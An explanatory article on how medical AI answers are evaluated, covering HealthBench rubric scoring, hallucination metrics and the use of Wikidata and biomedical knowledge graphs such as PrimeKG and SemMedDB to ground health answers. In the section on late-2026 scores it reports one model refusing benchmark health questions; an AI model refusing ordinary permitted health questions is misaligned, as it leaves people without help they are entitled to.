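A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should and should not do, so it can account for omissions. The best-known rubric-based benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. GPT-4.1 grades each answer by deciding whether it meets each criterion.

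According to *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench*, HealthBench's criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. The score therefore measures the overall quality of an answer, and hallucination is only one of the things that can lower it. A model may lose more points for failing to ask about other medicines than for getting a fact wrong.

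Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for faults, and an answer "meets" a negative criterion by committing the fault. The formula is:

```
score = clip( points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points, 0, 1 )
```

"Clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Suppose a woman asks about isotretinoin for severe acne, and the rubric (invented here for illustration) has four criteria:

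| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the drug causes birth defects | +8 |
| Mentions the need for blood tests | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Tells her to double the dose if her skin does not improve | −6 |

The positive points add up to 16. An answer in plain language that mentions blood tests but not birth defects scores 8/16, or 0.5. If it also tells her to double the dose, it scores (8 − 6)/16, or 0.125. A plain-language answer that gives the bad dosing advice and mentions neither blood tests nor birth defects comes to −3/16, which the formula clips to 0.

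An answer that meets all three positive criteria but includes the dangerous advice to double the dose scores (16 − 6)/16, or 0.625, which is higher than the first answer's score. Points for meeting positive criteria can therefore offset a serious error, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that the answer contains one.

Some newer benchmarks penalize certain errors more heavily than others. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some errors force the lowest mark of 1 out of 5 on the relevant rubric, whatever else the answer gets right. *WHBench* (2026), on women's health, deducts five points for failing a key safety criterion but only one for a formatting failure. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them, which guards against incomplete answers more than dangerous ones.

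Researchers clip scores at different stages. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets individual conversations score below zero and clips only the final average, so a very bad answer lowers the average more than it would if each conversation were clipped at zero first.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored both 46.5 and 90.9

HealthBench Consensus, one of several versions of HealthBench, uses only 34 criteria that several physicians validated, covering matters such as when to send someone to emergency care. Only a few apply to each conversation, and all carry positive points. The full HealthBench has many more criteria per conversation, including some that deduct points.

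Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested GPT-5.2 on the full HealthBench set, where it scored 46.5, and on HealthBench Consensus, where it scored 90.9. The margin of error on the Consensus score ran from 87.4 to 94.4 because they used only 150 conversations. The same model scored higher on Consensus because it only had to do a few things that nearly every doctor would expect and lost no points for faults, while the full set required it to cover a long list of specific points and avoid penalties. They made the comparison because the *Nature Medicine* study had reported a HealthBench score of 88.0, and they concluded that this must be a Consensus score.

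OpenAI's own results for older models show the same pattern:

| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

On the full HealthBench set, o3 scored almost 28 points higher than GPT-4o, but on HealthBench Consensus it scored only four points higher. GPT-4o scored near 90 on Consensus but zero on HealthBench Hard, a selection of especially difficult conversations. A Consensus score near 90 is therefore weak evidence that a model is good.

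HealthBench also includes "ideal" answers, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that these scored only about 47 on the full set and about 82 on Consensus. Rubrics that reward coverage are a more likely explanation than an overly harsh grader. Every positive criterion counts toward the maximum score, whether or not a sensible reply would mention it, and doctors tend to be brief. In WHBench, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, against 200 to 500 for a typical model. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru checked their grader for harshness, it agreed with physicians' judgments 82.5% of the time, about as often as HealthBench's original grader does.

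The ideal answers are a useful reference point, but models can outscore them. GPT-5.2 beat them by about nine points on Consensus, and o3 scored 59.8 on the full set in OpenAI's test. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru treat the ideal answers as the best possible, so their argument that no model can score 88 on a scale where those answers score 47 doesn't hold. Their conclusion about the 88.0 is still very plausible, because GPT-5.2 came close to that figure on Consensus but scored far below it on the full set.

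Although o3 scored higher than the much newer GPT-5.2, the two scores aren't comparable, because they come from different graders and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used only conversations with a single user message. They also found and fixed a bug in their grading software, undetectable from the final score alone, that had lowered scores by confusing "criterion not met" with a failure to read the grader's reply.

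### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI now reports results on HealthBench Professional, a newer rubric benchmark, and adjusts the scores for answer length. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 58.1%. OpenAI ran all the tests and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so small leads over a competitor should be treated with some caution. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5, a weaker model on this test, which may partly explain why Fable 5.1 scored below Fable 5. These scores cannot be compared with GPT-5.2's 46.5 or 90.9.

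Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of long medical records, shows more clearly where current models fail because it scores accuracy and completeness separately. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, but the highest completeness was only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. To pass, a response must be complete and must not contradict the record. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9% of the time. On this task, at least, the leading models now omit information far more often than they contradict the record. The test may still miss some hallucinations, because a model can invent a detail that isn't in the record without contradicting it.

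Studies can also compare a model's answers with doctors' answers. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. This is impressive for a free model, but OpenAI ran the study itself, and written answers are only a small part of a doctor's work.

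In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, a large difference across billions of health messages a week. The figure also depends on OpenAI's automatic monitors, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that another judge could give quite different rates.

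### What a high exam score leaves open

MedQA gives no credit for leaving a question blank, so a model scores best by always answering, since even a guess might be right. In a conversation with a patient, the same guessing produces unsupported claims.

AA-Omniscience measures this habit directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it as a test of factual recall, with 6,000 questions in six fields, including health. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the other ten therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 50 right and ten wrong and declines to answer 40 has a rate of 20%, although it gave the same number of wrong answers. The first model is far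 more accurate, but it guesses without warning when it lacks the correct answer, while the second usually declines.

A combined score can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* gives 30% of its weight to accuracy on health questions, 10% to avoiding hallucination, and the rest to other skills. Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52, but readers can't tell from these totals alone which of the three guesses least.

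A correct answer to a multiple-choice question does not prove that the model knew the fact. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which of several drugs treats a given condition, using 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The models were right about 84% of the time, largely because drug names contain clues to what the drugs do. On the one drug whose name contained no such clues, they were right once in 12 attempts. Exam marking can't distinguish a good inference from knowledge, and it doesn't assess the explanation. A model could choose the right antibiotic, justify it with a clinical trial that never took place, and still get full marks for the question on MedQA.

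## What Wikidata can and cannot answer about health

Wikidata works well for questions that a model can answer by following a chain of simple facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born?" *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, on 80 general questions of this kind, with and without access to Wikidata. With access, the model searched for each entity in the question, picked an item from a list of candidates and fetched the relevant properties. If that was not enough, it could write its own SPARQL query or read the first 8,000 words of the entity's Wikipedia article.

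The main evaluator, a model from Vectara that compares each answer with a reference, rated 31 of the 80 answers (38.75%) factual without Wikidata and 62 (77.5%) with it. A language model acting as judge accepted 31 and 60, and a stricter evaluator from AIMon accepted 26 and 48. All three measured a large gain, but Wikidata may not account for all of it, because the reference answers came mainly from Wikipedia, which the answering model could read only when it had the tools.

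Alsayyed and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved material supported each answer. It supported only 54 of the 79 answers, and the model refused to answer one other question. Of the 25 unsupported answers, 14 failed with all three evaluators and five passed with all three. Those five were probably correct, but a reader who checked the retrieved material would not have found the claim there.

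Questions from real users seem to be harder. Bayer reports in *“LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less” with Wikidata* (2023) that WikiSP, a Stanford system that translates questions into Wikidata queries, answered 65% of its test questions correctly. When a query returned nothing, the system fell back on GPT-3 and labelled the answer as a guess. Labelling guesses would be useful in health chatbots too.

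### How MultiHal tests Wikidata

MultiHal includes medical questions among thousands of general ones, which allows a direct comparison. Lavrinovics and colleagues gathered more than 31,000 questions from seven existing benchmarks and searched Wikidata for paths that might help a model answer them.

They first used Falcon 2.0, an entity linking tool, to find entities in the question and its correct answer. They kept the top three candidates for each. Falcon sometimes found the right entity in DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, but not in Wikidata, so they also translated its DBpedia matches into Wikidata items. They then searched for paths of up to two hops from an entity in the question to an entity in the answer. For example, if a question asked what causes tuberculosis, the search would start at the disease and look for a path to the bacterium.

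The search produced about 140,000 paths, many of them useless, so GPT-4o mini filtered them. If a question had more than ten paths, the model picked the ten most relevant twice, with the paths in a different order each time, and Lavrinovics and colleagues kept only those it picked both times. The model then rated each path from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (directly answers the question), and they discarded everything rated 3 or below. This left 25,905 paths for 7,095 questions.

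MultiHal's search for Wikidata paths needs the correct answer, which a chatbot replying to a patient does not have. MultiHal's results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what Wikidata paths can contribute than to a forecast of how a working system would do.

Three models answered each question with and without a path in the prompt, in English and in machine translations into five other European languages. Each answer's score was its semantic similarity to the reference. A small language model turns the two texts into vectors u and v, each scaled to length 1, and the score is their dot product, u · v. Two texts with nearly the same meaning should score close to 1.

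Paths helped a great deal overall. Llama 3.3 70B's average score in English rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The medical questions were a different matter, as these averages over all six languages show (the first figure is without a path, the second with one):

| Questions | Number | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, PubMed | 182 | 0.645 → 0.167 | 0.650 → 0.553 | 0.713 → 0.689 |
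| HaluBench, COVID | 7 | 0.681 → 0.696 | 0.577 → 0.692 | 0.632 → 0.716 |
| TruthfulQA, health | 2 | 0.589 → 0.348 | 0.549 → 0.518 | 0.612 → 0.555 |
| SimpleQA, science and technology | 304 | 0.316 → 0.709 | 0.246 → 0.607 | 0.200 → 0.431 |
| HaluEval, general | 3,420 | 0.539 → 0.776 | 0.409 → 0.617 | 0.386 → 0.517 |

The COVID row covers only seven questions and the TruthfulQA row only two, which is too few to support any conclusion. Each model also answered each prompt only once, with settings that make its answers vary from run to run. Only the PubMed row includes enough questions for its result to need an explanation.

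Missing medical facts in Wikidata are a poor explanation for the falling scores on the PubMed questions. Every question in the table had at least one path that GPT-4o mini had rated 4 or 5, because questions for which the search found nothing useful had dropped out before the models answered anything. Missing facts may well explain why only two TruthfulQA health questions remained. Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest that a medical graph such as PrimeKG could improve the results.

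### Correct answers with low scores

Answer length may explain much of the fall on PubMed questions. When the prompt contained a path, the model was told to give only the answer. Without a path, it was told to give a precise and concise answer, which leaves more room for a full sentence. Reference answers average 273 characters in HaluBench, 14 in HaluEval and 11 in SimpleQA. A one-word reply can match a one-word reference perfectly, but it will look very different from a reference of two or three sentences.

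The effect can be large. In one of MultiHal's examples, a model replied "Yes" when asked whether all mammals are vertebrates, and scored only 0.34 against the reference "Yes, all mammals are vertebrates". This appears to be the only question in its category, where adding paths lowered Gemini's average from 0.796 to 0.256 and raised GPT-4o mini's from 0.944 to 0.995. Gemini's average fell more here than on PubMed questions, although the answer was probably right.

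Wrong answers can also score well. When asked which meal of the day is the most important, a model given a path replied "Breakfast", but according to the reference, the evidence is inconclusive. The reply scored 0.66, almost twice the score of the correct answer about mammals.

An early trial with Gemini supports the same conclusion. Before filtering by rating, the PubMed paths had an average rating of 2.9 out of 5, slightly better than the 2.6 for HaluEval. Yet answers scored 0.19 on the PubMed questions and 0.81 on the HaluEval questions. If bad paths were the main problem, they should have lowered the HaluEval scores at least as much.

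The drop from 0.645 to 0.167 is weak evidence that Wikidata made Gemini hallucinate more. Similarity to a reference answer doesn't measure false or unsupported statements, and Lavrinovics and colleagues acknowledge that it can penalise short, direct answers. Someone would have to mark the PubMed answers right or wrong to find out how the paths affected accuracy.

Even if the metric accounts for most of the drop, a Wikidata lookup can still fail to answer a health question for three reasons. The fact may be missing from Wikidata, the software may link to the wrong entity or query the wrong relation, or the answer may be a research finding that no single triple records. MultiHal's scores do not separate these causes, but other studies give some idea of each.

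### Missing facts

Wikidata's item on tuberculosis illustrates what the graph holds for a well-known disease. According to Darari's *Ontology-Based Prompt Engineering for Text-to-SPARQL* (2026), the item and those linked to it give the cause (*Mycobacterium tuberculosis*), the route of transmission (through the air), a common symptom (cough), an examination (chest X-ray), a drug (isoniazid) and a vaccine (BCG). They also give the disease's codes in the International Classification of Diseases and the medical specialty that treats it.

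These facts would answer many basic questions, but they are not enough to guide treatment. For example, a list of drugs for active tuberculosis does not include the instruction to take several of them together for months. Doctors combine the drugs partly because a single drug can let resistant bacteria take over.

The item's figure of 10.4 million cases worldwide dates from 2016. Wikidata can record a number's date as a qualifier, an extra detail attached to a statement, but a simple query returns only the number. For example, the standard property lookup in Alsayyed and colleagues' system leaves out qualifiers. A chatbot that uses such a lookup could present a ten-year-old count as current.

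For medicine as a whole, Turki, Shafee and colleagues, in *Wikidata* (2019), counted how many statements about each type of medical item had a reference:

| Type of item | Items | Statements with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Human genes | 58,691 | 98.1% |
| Human proteins | 25,482 | 90.5% |
| Diseases | 11,447 | 72.6% |
| Drugs | 2,713 | 68.1% |
| Therapies | 487 | 28.7% |
| Surgical procedures | 244 | 19.2% |

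Overall, 88.1% of the statements have a reference, but this share is high because most of the statements are about genes and proteins. Without those, it falls to about 68%. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) found that 77% of all Wikidata claims had at least one reference. References are scarcest for treatments and operations, where patients and doctors would find them most useful. A reference lets readers check a statement, but the source may not support it.

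The same audit found that many medical signs, tests, diagnostic methods and surgical procedures had no Wikidata item. Wikidata also had no record of the interaction between fentanyl, a strong opioid, and amiodarone, a heart drug, until the researchers added it. The researchers all belonged to WikiProject Medicine, the volunteer group that works on Wikidata's medical content, so they had little reason to exaggerate its gaps.

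Wikidata's uneven coverage has a lot to do with who edits it. Anyone can edit it, with or without an account, and automated programs (bots) also make edits (Farda-Sarbas and Müller-Birn, *Wikidata from a Research Perspective*, 2019). Bots are good at copying large, well-structured databases. According to *Wikidata as a knowledge graph for the life sciences* (2020), the graph held more than 1.1 million genes and 940,000 proteins from 201 groups of organisms, with data from established sources such as NCBI Gene and UniProt. It held only 1,502 human genetic variants, chosen for their medical relevance. No equally well-structured database contains everything a surgeon knows about an operation, so bots have no such source to copy.

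A later audit, *A framework for integrating biomedical knowledge in Wikidata* (Turki, Chebil and colleagues, 2024), examined 109,302 relations between items linked to Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), using data from August 2023. MeSH is the vocabulary librarians use to index papers in PubMed. Most of these relations only classify things, for example recording that one disease is a type of another. The audit's percentages imply only about 3,700 usable relations from a disease to a drug or therapy, and about 2,200 from a disease to a symptom.

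Turki and colleagues also looked for associations in PubMed that Wikidata lacked. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two keywords appear on the same paper with how often they would do so by chance:

```
PMI(x, y) = log2( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )
```

A score of 2 means that the two keywords appear together four times as often as they would by chance. Among the 5,000 most common keywords, 835,111 pairs scored at least 2 but had no relation in Wikidata.

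Two keywords can appear together often because many studies tested a treatment and found that it didn't work, so the 835,111 pairs can't all be counted as missing medical facts. The associations were also mostly weak, with about 60% of the pairs scoring below 3. Turki and colleagues used a classifier to name the relation in each pair, but it could not do so for 69% of them. It labelled only 7,729 pairs as a drug and a condition it treats, and 6,432 as a significant drug interaction. These predictions still need checking, but even a fraction of them would add a lot to what Wikidata has on treatments.

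In the same audit, Turki and colleagues found no support in PubMed for 45.8% of a sample of 1,000 Wikidata relations without references. This figure is weak evidence of how often Wikidata is wrong about medicine, because 9.4% of the sample concerned diplomatic relations between countries, which medical journals seldom discuss, and only about 1% concerned drug treatments.

### Wrong links and faulty queries

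A chatbot has to find a fact in Wikidata before it can use it. Lavrinovics and colleagues report that Falcon 2.0 often extracted irrelevant entities, which led to many of the low-rated paths. Some questions were probably excluded from MultiHal for this reason, even though Wikidata held the fact needed to answer them.

The tuberculosis study tested questions about relations that Wikidata holds, so most failures came from the search and not from the graph. Darari wrote 30 questions based on ten originals and had small language models turn them into SPARQL. The score was the number of correct answers returned, divided by the total number of returned and correct answers combined, without duplicates. A query that returned one of two correct symptoms and nothing else would score 0.5.

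With a plain prompt, the models got none of the 30 questions right. Wikidata identifies everything by number, so a model would have to remember, for example, that tuberculosis is Q12204 and "has cause" is P828. Darari then added software that looked up the disease's number, found the properties closest in meaning to the question, and gave the model both, along with example queries. With this help, the largest model, gpt-oss:20b, got 24 questions right, and the three smaller ones got between 11 and 13.

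The remaining errors were mostly in linking and in the choice of property. For a question about which disease the Mantoux test diagnoses, gpt-oss:20b used the property "positive diagnostic predictor", but Wikidata stores the fact under "medical examination". For a question about which event commemorates tuberculosis, the software linked to the answer, World Tuberculosis Day, instead of the disease. Llama 3.2 queried the cause of a person when the question was about his cause of death.

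The test used only thirty questions about one disease, and the models were small enough to run on a laptop. A leading model from late 2026 would probably write better queries, but it would still depend on the links stored in the graph, some of which are wrong. In the 2023 audit, 8.3% of the MeSH identifiers in Wikidata were inaccurate, so a program that used them to find PubMed papers about a Wikidata item would sometimes find papers on the wrong subject. All 849 links to the Symptom Ontology, a standard list of symptoms, failed to match because the identifiers lacked a prefix, which is easy to fix once noticed.

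### Findings that no triple states

Some health questions cannot be answered with a triple. HaluBench's PubMed questions are about the findings of research papers, such as whether a treatment helped a certain group of patients. A useful answer has to cover the treatment, what the researchers compared it with, the patients, the outcome and the strength of the evidence. Wikidata's qualifiers could hold some of this, but an editor would have to enter it for that study.

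For the breakfast question, the path began at an item called "Is breakfast the most important meal of the day?", apparently the title of a paper, and went through the paper's main subject, breakfast, to "meal". Every triple in that path is true, but they record only what the paper is about, not what it concluded. The path led from the question the model was asked to the word "breakfast", and the model gave the answer that the path seemed to suggest.

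The same query might not work today because Wikidata's main graph no longer includes scholarly articles. In this case, removing the path through those articles might have improved the answer.

Another MultiHal question is whether tap water is safe to drink. The correct answer is that it depends on where you are. The path went from tap water to liquid water, then to its use as drinking water, and the model replied that tap water is used as drinking water. That is true in general, but it could be dangerous for a traveller where the supply is unsafe. GPT-4o mini had rated this path highly enough to keep it, presumably because the path connects the right words. More triples about water would help only if they included local conditions and the software had the person's location.

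These failures are the hardest to fix. Editors can add a missing fact, and developers can improve a linking tool, but answering a question about the balance of evidence requires the studies themselves or a good summary of them. I think such questions and the bias against short answers together explain more of the PubMed result than gaps in Wikidata do.

### Breadth, languages and open editing

Wikidata's breadth helps with questions that cross subjects, because it connects diseases and drugs with hospitals, companies, researchers, places and historical people. One of Darari's questions was about the death of General Soedirman, an Indonesian military leader who died of tuberculosis. A graph limited to biomedicine would probably not include him. A public-health chatbot might need the same range to answer questions about clinics, campaigns or the countries an outbreak affects.

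Wikidata also has names for medical concepts in many languages, which helps software link questions that aren't in English to the right concepts. In August 2023 it had 10,618 items from the Disease Ontology, a standard classification of diseases. All of them had an English name, 60% had a French one, 29% a Spanish one and 17% a Russian one, so a Russian speaker with an uncommon illness would often find no match. Although 132 languages had names for more than 50 of these diseases, Farda-Sarbas and Müller-Birn report that most of the languages in Wikidata have almost no coverage.

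Wikidata releases its data under CC0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it without asking permission or giving credit. Many medical databases charge a subscription or set conditions on reuse. A small clinic or a developer in a poor country may find a free graph with gaps more useful than a better one they cannot afford.

Editors can also correct Wikidata at any time, as the researchers did when they added the missing fentanyl interaction. In 2019 it had more than 18,000 active editors and was edited more often than Wikipedia. Open editing also lets people add mistakes or vandalise items, and researchers have built several programs to detect harmful edits. When sources disagree, Wikidata can include contradictory statements. This records the disagreement accurately, but software that takes the first statement it finds may pass on only one side of it.

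## What biomedical graphs contain and how accurate they are

Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest replacing Wikidata with PrimeKG or a PubMed graph for medical questions. PrimeKG merges databases that specialists maintain, while software builds a PubMed graph by extracting facts from papers. Merging usually gives more accurate facts, but they are only as complete and recent as the source databases. Extraction can cover millions of papers but introduces many more errors.

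### How PrimeKG merges 20 sources

Chandak, Huang and Zitnik built PrimeKG from 20 sources, most of which they downloaded on 31 May 2021 (*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, 2023). Its links between drugs and diseases come from DrugCentral, its side effects from SIDER, its drug interactions from DrugBank, and its signs and symptoms of diseases from the Human Phenotype Ontology. Other sources cover genes, proteins, anatomy and environmental exposures.

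The sources use different names and codes for the same thing, so Chandak and colleagues chose one vocabulary for each type of node and translated the others into it. For diseases they chose MONDO, which combines several older disease lists. They matched UMLS codes to MONDO directly and through other vocabularies, such as the International Classification of Diseases.

Databases divide diseases differently, which makes it hard to decide what should count as one disease in a graph. For autism, UMLS has 192 related concepts, MONDO has 37 and Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, has six, while clinical research has identified three subtypes. Many of MONDO's entries, such as "Autism, susceptibility to, 1", have no apparent clinical meaning. Chandak and colleagues therefore grouped diseases whose names differed only in a final number, Roman numeral or short code. They then compared the group names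 using ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text, and approved the closest matches by hand. This reduced 22,205 disease concepts to 17,080.

Grouping diseases with similar names into one node makes the graph easier to search, but it can join diseases that doctors treat separately. For example, neurofibromatosis type 1 and type 2 have different genetic causes and produce different tumours, yet their names differ only in the final number. If they shared a node, a drug for one would appear to treat both.

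Another step removed duplicate nodes for conditions that appeared both as a disease and as a symptom or side effect. Chandak and colleagues kept the disease node and dropped any side-effect edge that pointed to the other copy. SIDER had supplied 202,736 side-effect links, but PrimeKG has 64,784. Some of the missing links were probably lost because the drug or side effect had no match in the chosen vocabularies. But this step dropped links to side effects that are also diseases, which often matter more to patients than side effects such as dry mouth.

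The finished graph has 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relationships. The file has 8,100,498 rows because it stores every relationship in both directions, so anyone who counts rows counts each fact twice. These are the relationships that matter most for health questions, along with the two largest groups, each counted once:

| Relationship | Number | Share of graph |
|---|---|---|
| Protein present in a part of the body | 1,518,203 | 37.5% |
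| Drug interacts with drug | 1,336,314 | 33.0% |
| Disease has symptom or sign | 150,317 | 3.7% |
| Drug has side effect | 64,784 | 1.6% |
| Drug contraindicated in disease | 30,675 | 0.8% |
| Drug indicated for disease | 9,388 | 0.2% |
| Drug used off-label for disease | 2,568 | 0.1% |

Only about 1% of PrimeKG consists of its three drug–disease relations, one of which is off-label use, where doctors prescribe a drug for a condition it isn't formally approved to treat. The graph is mainly a tool for biologists looking for new uses for drugs, and its four million relationships are a poor measure of how well it can answer a patient's questions.

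The paper's description of the DrugCentral data gives 26,698 indications and 8,642 contraindications, but these numbers are almost certainly swapped. The paper's own table of edges has more than three contraindications for every indication, as does a later count in *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), an audit of how often written sources mention what drugs treat and who should avoid them.

PrimeKG covers 90.8% of the 9,348 rare diseases in Orphanet. But it has fewer indications than diseases, so at least 7,692 of its 17,080 diseases have no approved drug listed. For many rare diseases this is correct, because no approved drug exists.

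PrimeKG also attaches written descriptions to many of its nodes, including Mayo Clinic text on symptoms, complications and when to see a doctor. This text could be more useful to a patient than any edge in the graph, but a system that fetches only triples never uses it.

### Other graphs and their contents

Several other graphs come up repeatedly in work on medical question answering:

| Graph | Size | Source of the facts | Useful for patient questions | Date | Access |
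|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG | 129,375 nodes | 20 databases and vocabularies | Indications, contraindications, side effects, symptoms | Mid-2021 | Free download |
| UMLS | More than 200 vocabularies | Medical vocabularies | Synonyms, definitions, drug ingredients | Two releases a year | Free licence, with registration |
| SPOKE | 27 million nodes | 41 databases, 11 ontologies | Links between drugs, diseases and symptoms | Described in 2023 | Largely behind a paywall |
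| Hetionet | About 47,000 nodes | Public databases | Treatment, symptom relief | 2017 | Free download |
| DRKG | 97,238 nodes | Databases, including Hetionet | Treatments, side effects | 2020 | Free download |
| SemMedDB | About 98 million triples | PubMed abstracts | Treatments, causes, diagnosis | June 2019 for this count | Public |
| PubMed Knowledge Graph | 29 million abstracts | Abstracts, author and funding records | Which papers mention a drug or disease | 2020 | Open |

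UMLS differs from the others because it is mainly a dictionary for entity linking, although it also contains some medical relations.

Hetionet is much smaller than PrimeKG, but it separates drugs that treat a disease from drugs that relieve symptoms without curing it. It has 755 "treats" edges and 390 "palliates" edges. PrimeKG puts both under "indication", so it can't be used to answer a patient who asks whether a drug will cure them or only make them feel better.

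Published comparisons of these graphs can be unreliable. Chandak and colleagues report that SPOKE is limited to 137 diseases, but the paper they cite for this describes Hetionet. Their claim that PrimeKG covers ten to a hundred times as many diseases as earlier graphs therefore may not hold for SPOKE. *MEDAKA* (Sengupta, Selby and colleagues, 2025), the source of the node counts for SPOKE and DRKG above, lists PrimeKG as having neither contraindications nor side effects, although PrimeKG has both. A developer who relied on that comparison to find a graph with this information would wrongly rule out PrimeKG.

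### How software extracts triples from PubMed

SemMedDB is one of the largest graphs derived from PubMed. Its triples come from SemRep, a program that the US National Library of Medicine developed and that Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues describe in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (2020). By June 2019, SemRep had extracted about 98 million triples from more than 29 million abstracts.

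SemRep works on one sentence at a time. Kilicoglu and colleagues give the example "MRI revealed a lacunar infarction in the left internal capsule", which reports a small stroke deep in the brain. SemRep looks up the words in a medical dictionary, groups them into phrases and matches each phrase to a UMLS concept. It then applies grammatical rules to find words that signal a relation and the phrases they connect. From this sentence it produces two triples:

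```
(magnetic resonance imaging, diagnoses, lacunar infarction)
(left internal capsule, location_of, lacunar infarction)
```

Matching phrases to concepts causes the most trouble. UMLS lists "influenza" as a name for both the illness and the influenza vaccine, because one of its source vocabularies uses the word for the vaccine. A program that picked the wrong concept could record a symptom of flu as a side effect of the vaccine. SemRep's developers block many such matches by rule and keep a list of 706 more, including one between the ordinary word "best" and an inherited eye disease.

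Kilicoglu and colleagues measured SemRep's accuracy against text that people had annotated by hand. They report precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall, the share of the triples in the text that the program finds:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-annotated text, strict marking | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Hand-annotated text, relaxed marking | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 0.90 | 0.24 |

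Kilicoglu and colleagues consider the relaxed figures a fairer measure of SemRep's performance. Even by these figures, nearly a third of the triples it extracted were wrong, and it missed more than half of the relations in the text. If those precision figures held across SemMedDB, between 30 and 44 million of its 98 million triples would contain an error. This is a rough estimate, since the test collection may not resemble PubMed as a whole.

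The third row shows that accuracy depends heavily on the relation. Nine out of ten of the chemical-causes-disease relationships that SemRep extracted were correct, but it found only about a quarter of all such relationships. Its recall rose to 0.35 when Kilicoglu and colleagues counted only relationships stated within a single sentence.

Users can also get better results by being selective. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* describes a system that searches SemMedDB together with several curated databases. Of the 435 results from SemMedDB, 376 (86.4%) were correct. Every result from the three curated databases the paper checked was correct, which is good evidence that expert curation still produces more accurate facts than automatic extraction.

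*DrugReX* (2025), a system for finding new uses for existing drugs, uses SemMedDB's triples from abstracts and triples that SemRep extracted from 5.6 million full-text articles, with language models trained to remove errors. SemRep's original vocabulary had no entry for COVID-19, so the developers had to update it. A graph built from current papers can therefore miss a new disease if the extraction tool's vocabulary is out of date.

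### The PubMed graph that MultiHal cites

Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest a "PubMed" graph and cite *Building a PubMed knowledge graph* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) for it. This graph is different from SemMedDB. Xu and colleagues used a language model called BioBERT to find the genes, diseases, drugs, species and mutations named in 29 million abstracts. They linked these to the papers' authors, the authors' employers and the grants that funded the research.

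That makes the graph useful for finding who studies a disease. But the method identifies entities without extracting the relations between them, so it can record that a paper mentions a drug and a disease, but not that the drug treats the disease. *MedGraph*, a search system for PubMed, uses the same kind of triple, in which a drug "isMentionedIn" an article.

Xu and colleagues' graph contains no findings, so it would probably not help much with MultiHal's PubMed questions. It might produce more misleading paths like the one about breakfast. PrimeKG is the better of the two suggestions, at least for questions about drugs.

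### What abstracts seldom mention

PubMed abstracts leave out many of the facts that patients need, so a graph built from them would have some gaps even with better software. Rayeed and colleagues took 574 drugs from PrimeKG and picked three indications and three contraindications for each. They checked whether up to 40 PubMed abstracts about the drug named those diseases. Half of the abstracts came from a search targeting adverse effects and contraindications.

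The abstracts named 26.3% of the indications but only 11.4% of the contraindications. The gap is plausible because most clinical papers report whether a treatment works, and few list everyone who should avoid it. Both figures understate what PubMed contains, since the sample had only 40 abstracts per drug and the matching program missed some rewordings. Even so, a graph built from abstracts will probably be much more useful for finding a drug to treat a condition than for identifying patients who shouldn't take it.

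Official drug labels did not have this imbalance. For the 472 drugs with a label from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the full label listed 23.7% of PrimeKG's indications and 22.9% of its contraindications. Both figures are low, partly because PrimeKG often lists a specific subtype of a disease where the label lists only the general condition.

### Triples from drug leaflets

Sengupta and colleagues built MEDAKA, a graph of 41,142 nodes and 466,359 edges, from about 13,000 leaflets downloaded from Ireland's medicines regulator. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to turn each leaflet into triples. The triples cover side effects, warnings, contraindications, ingredients, dosage, storage, and the colour and shape of the medicine.

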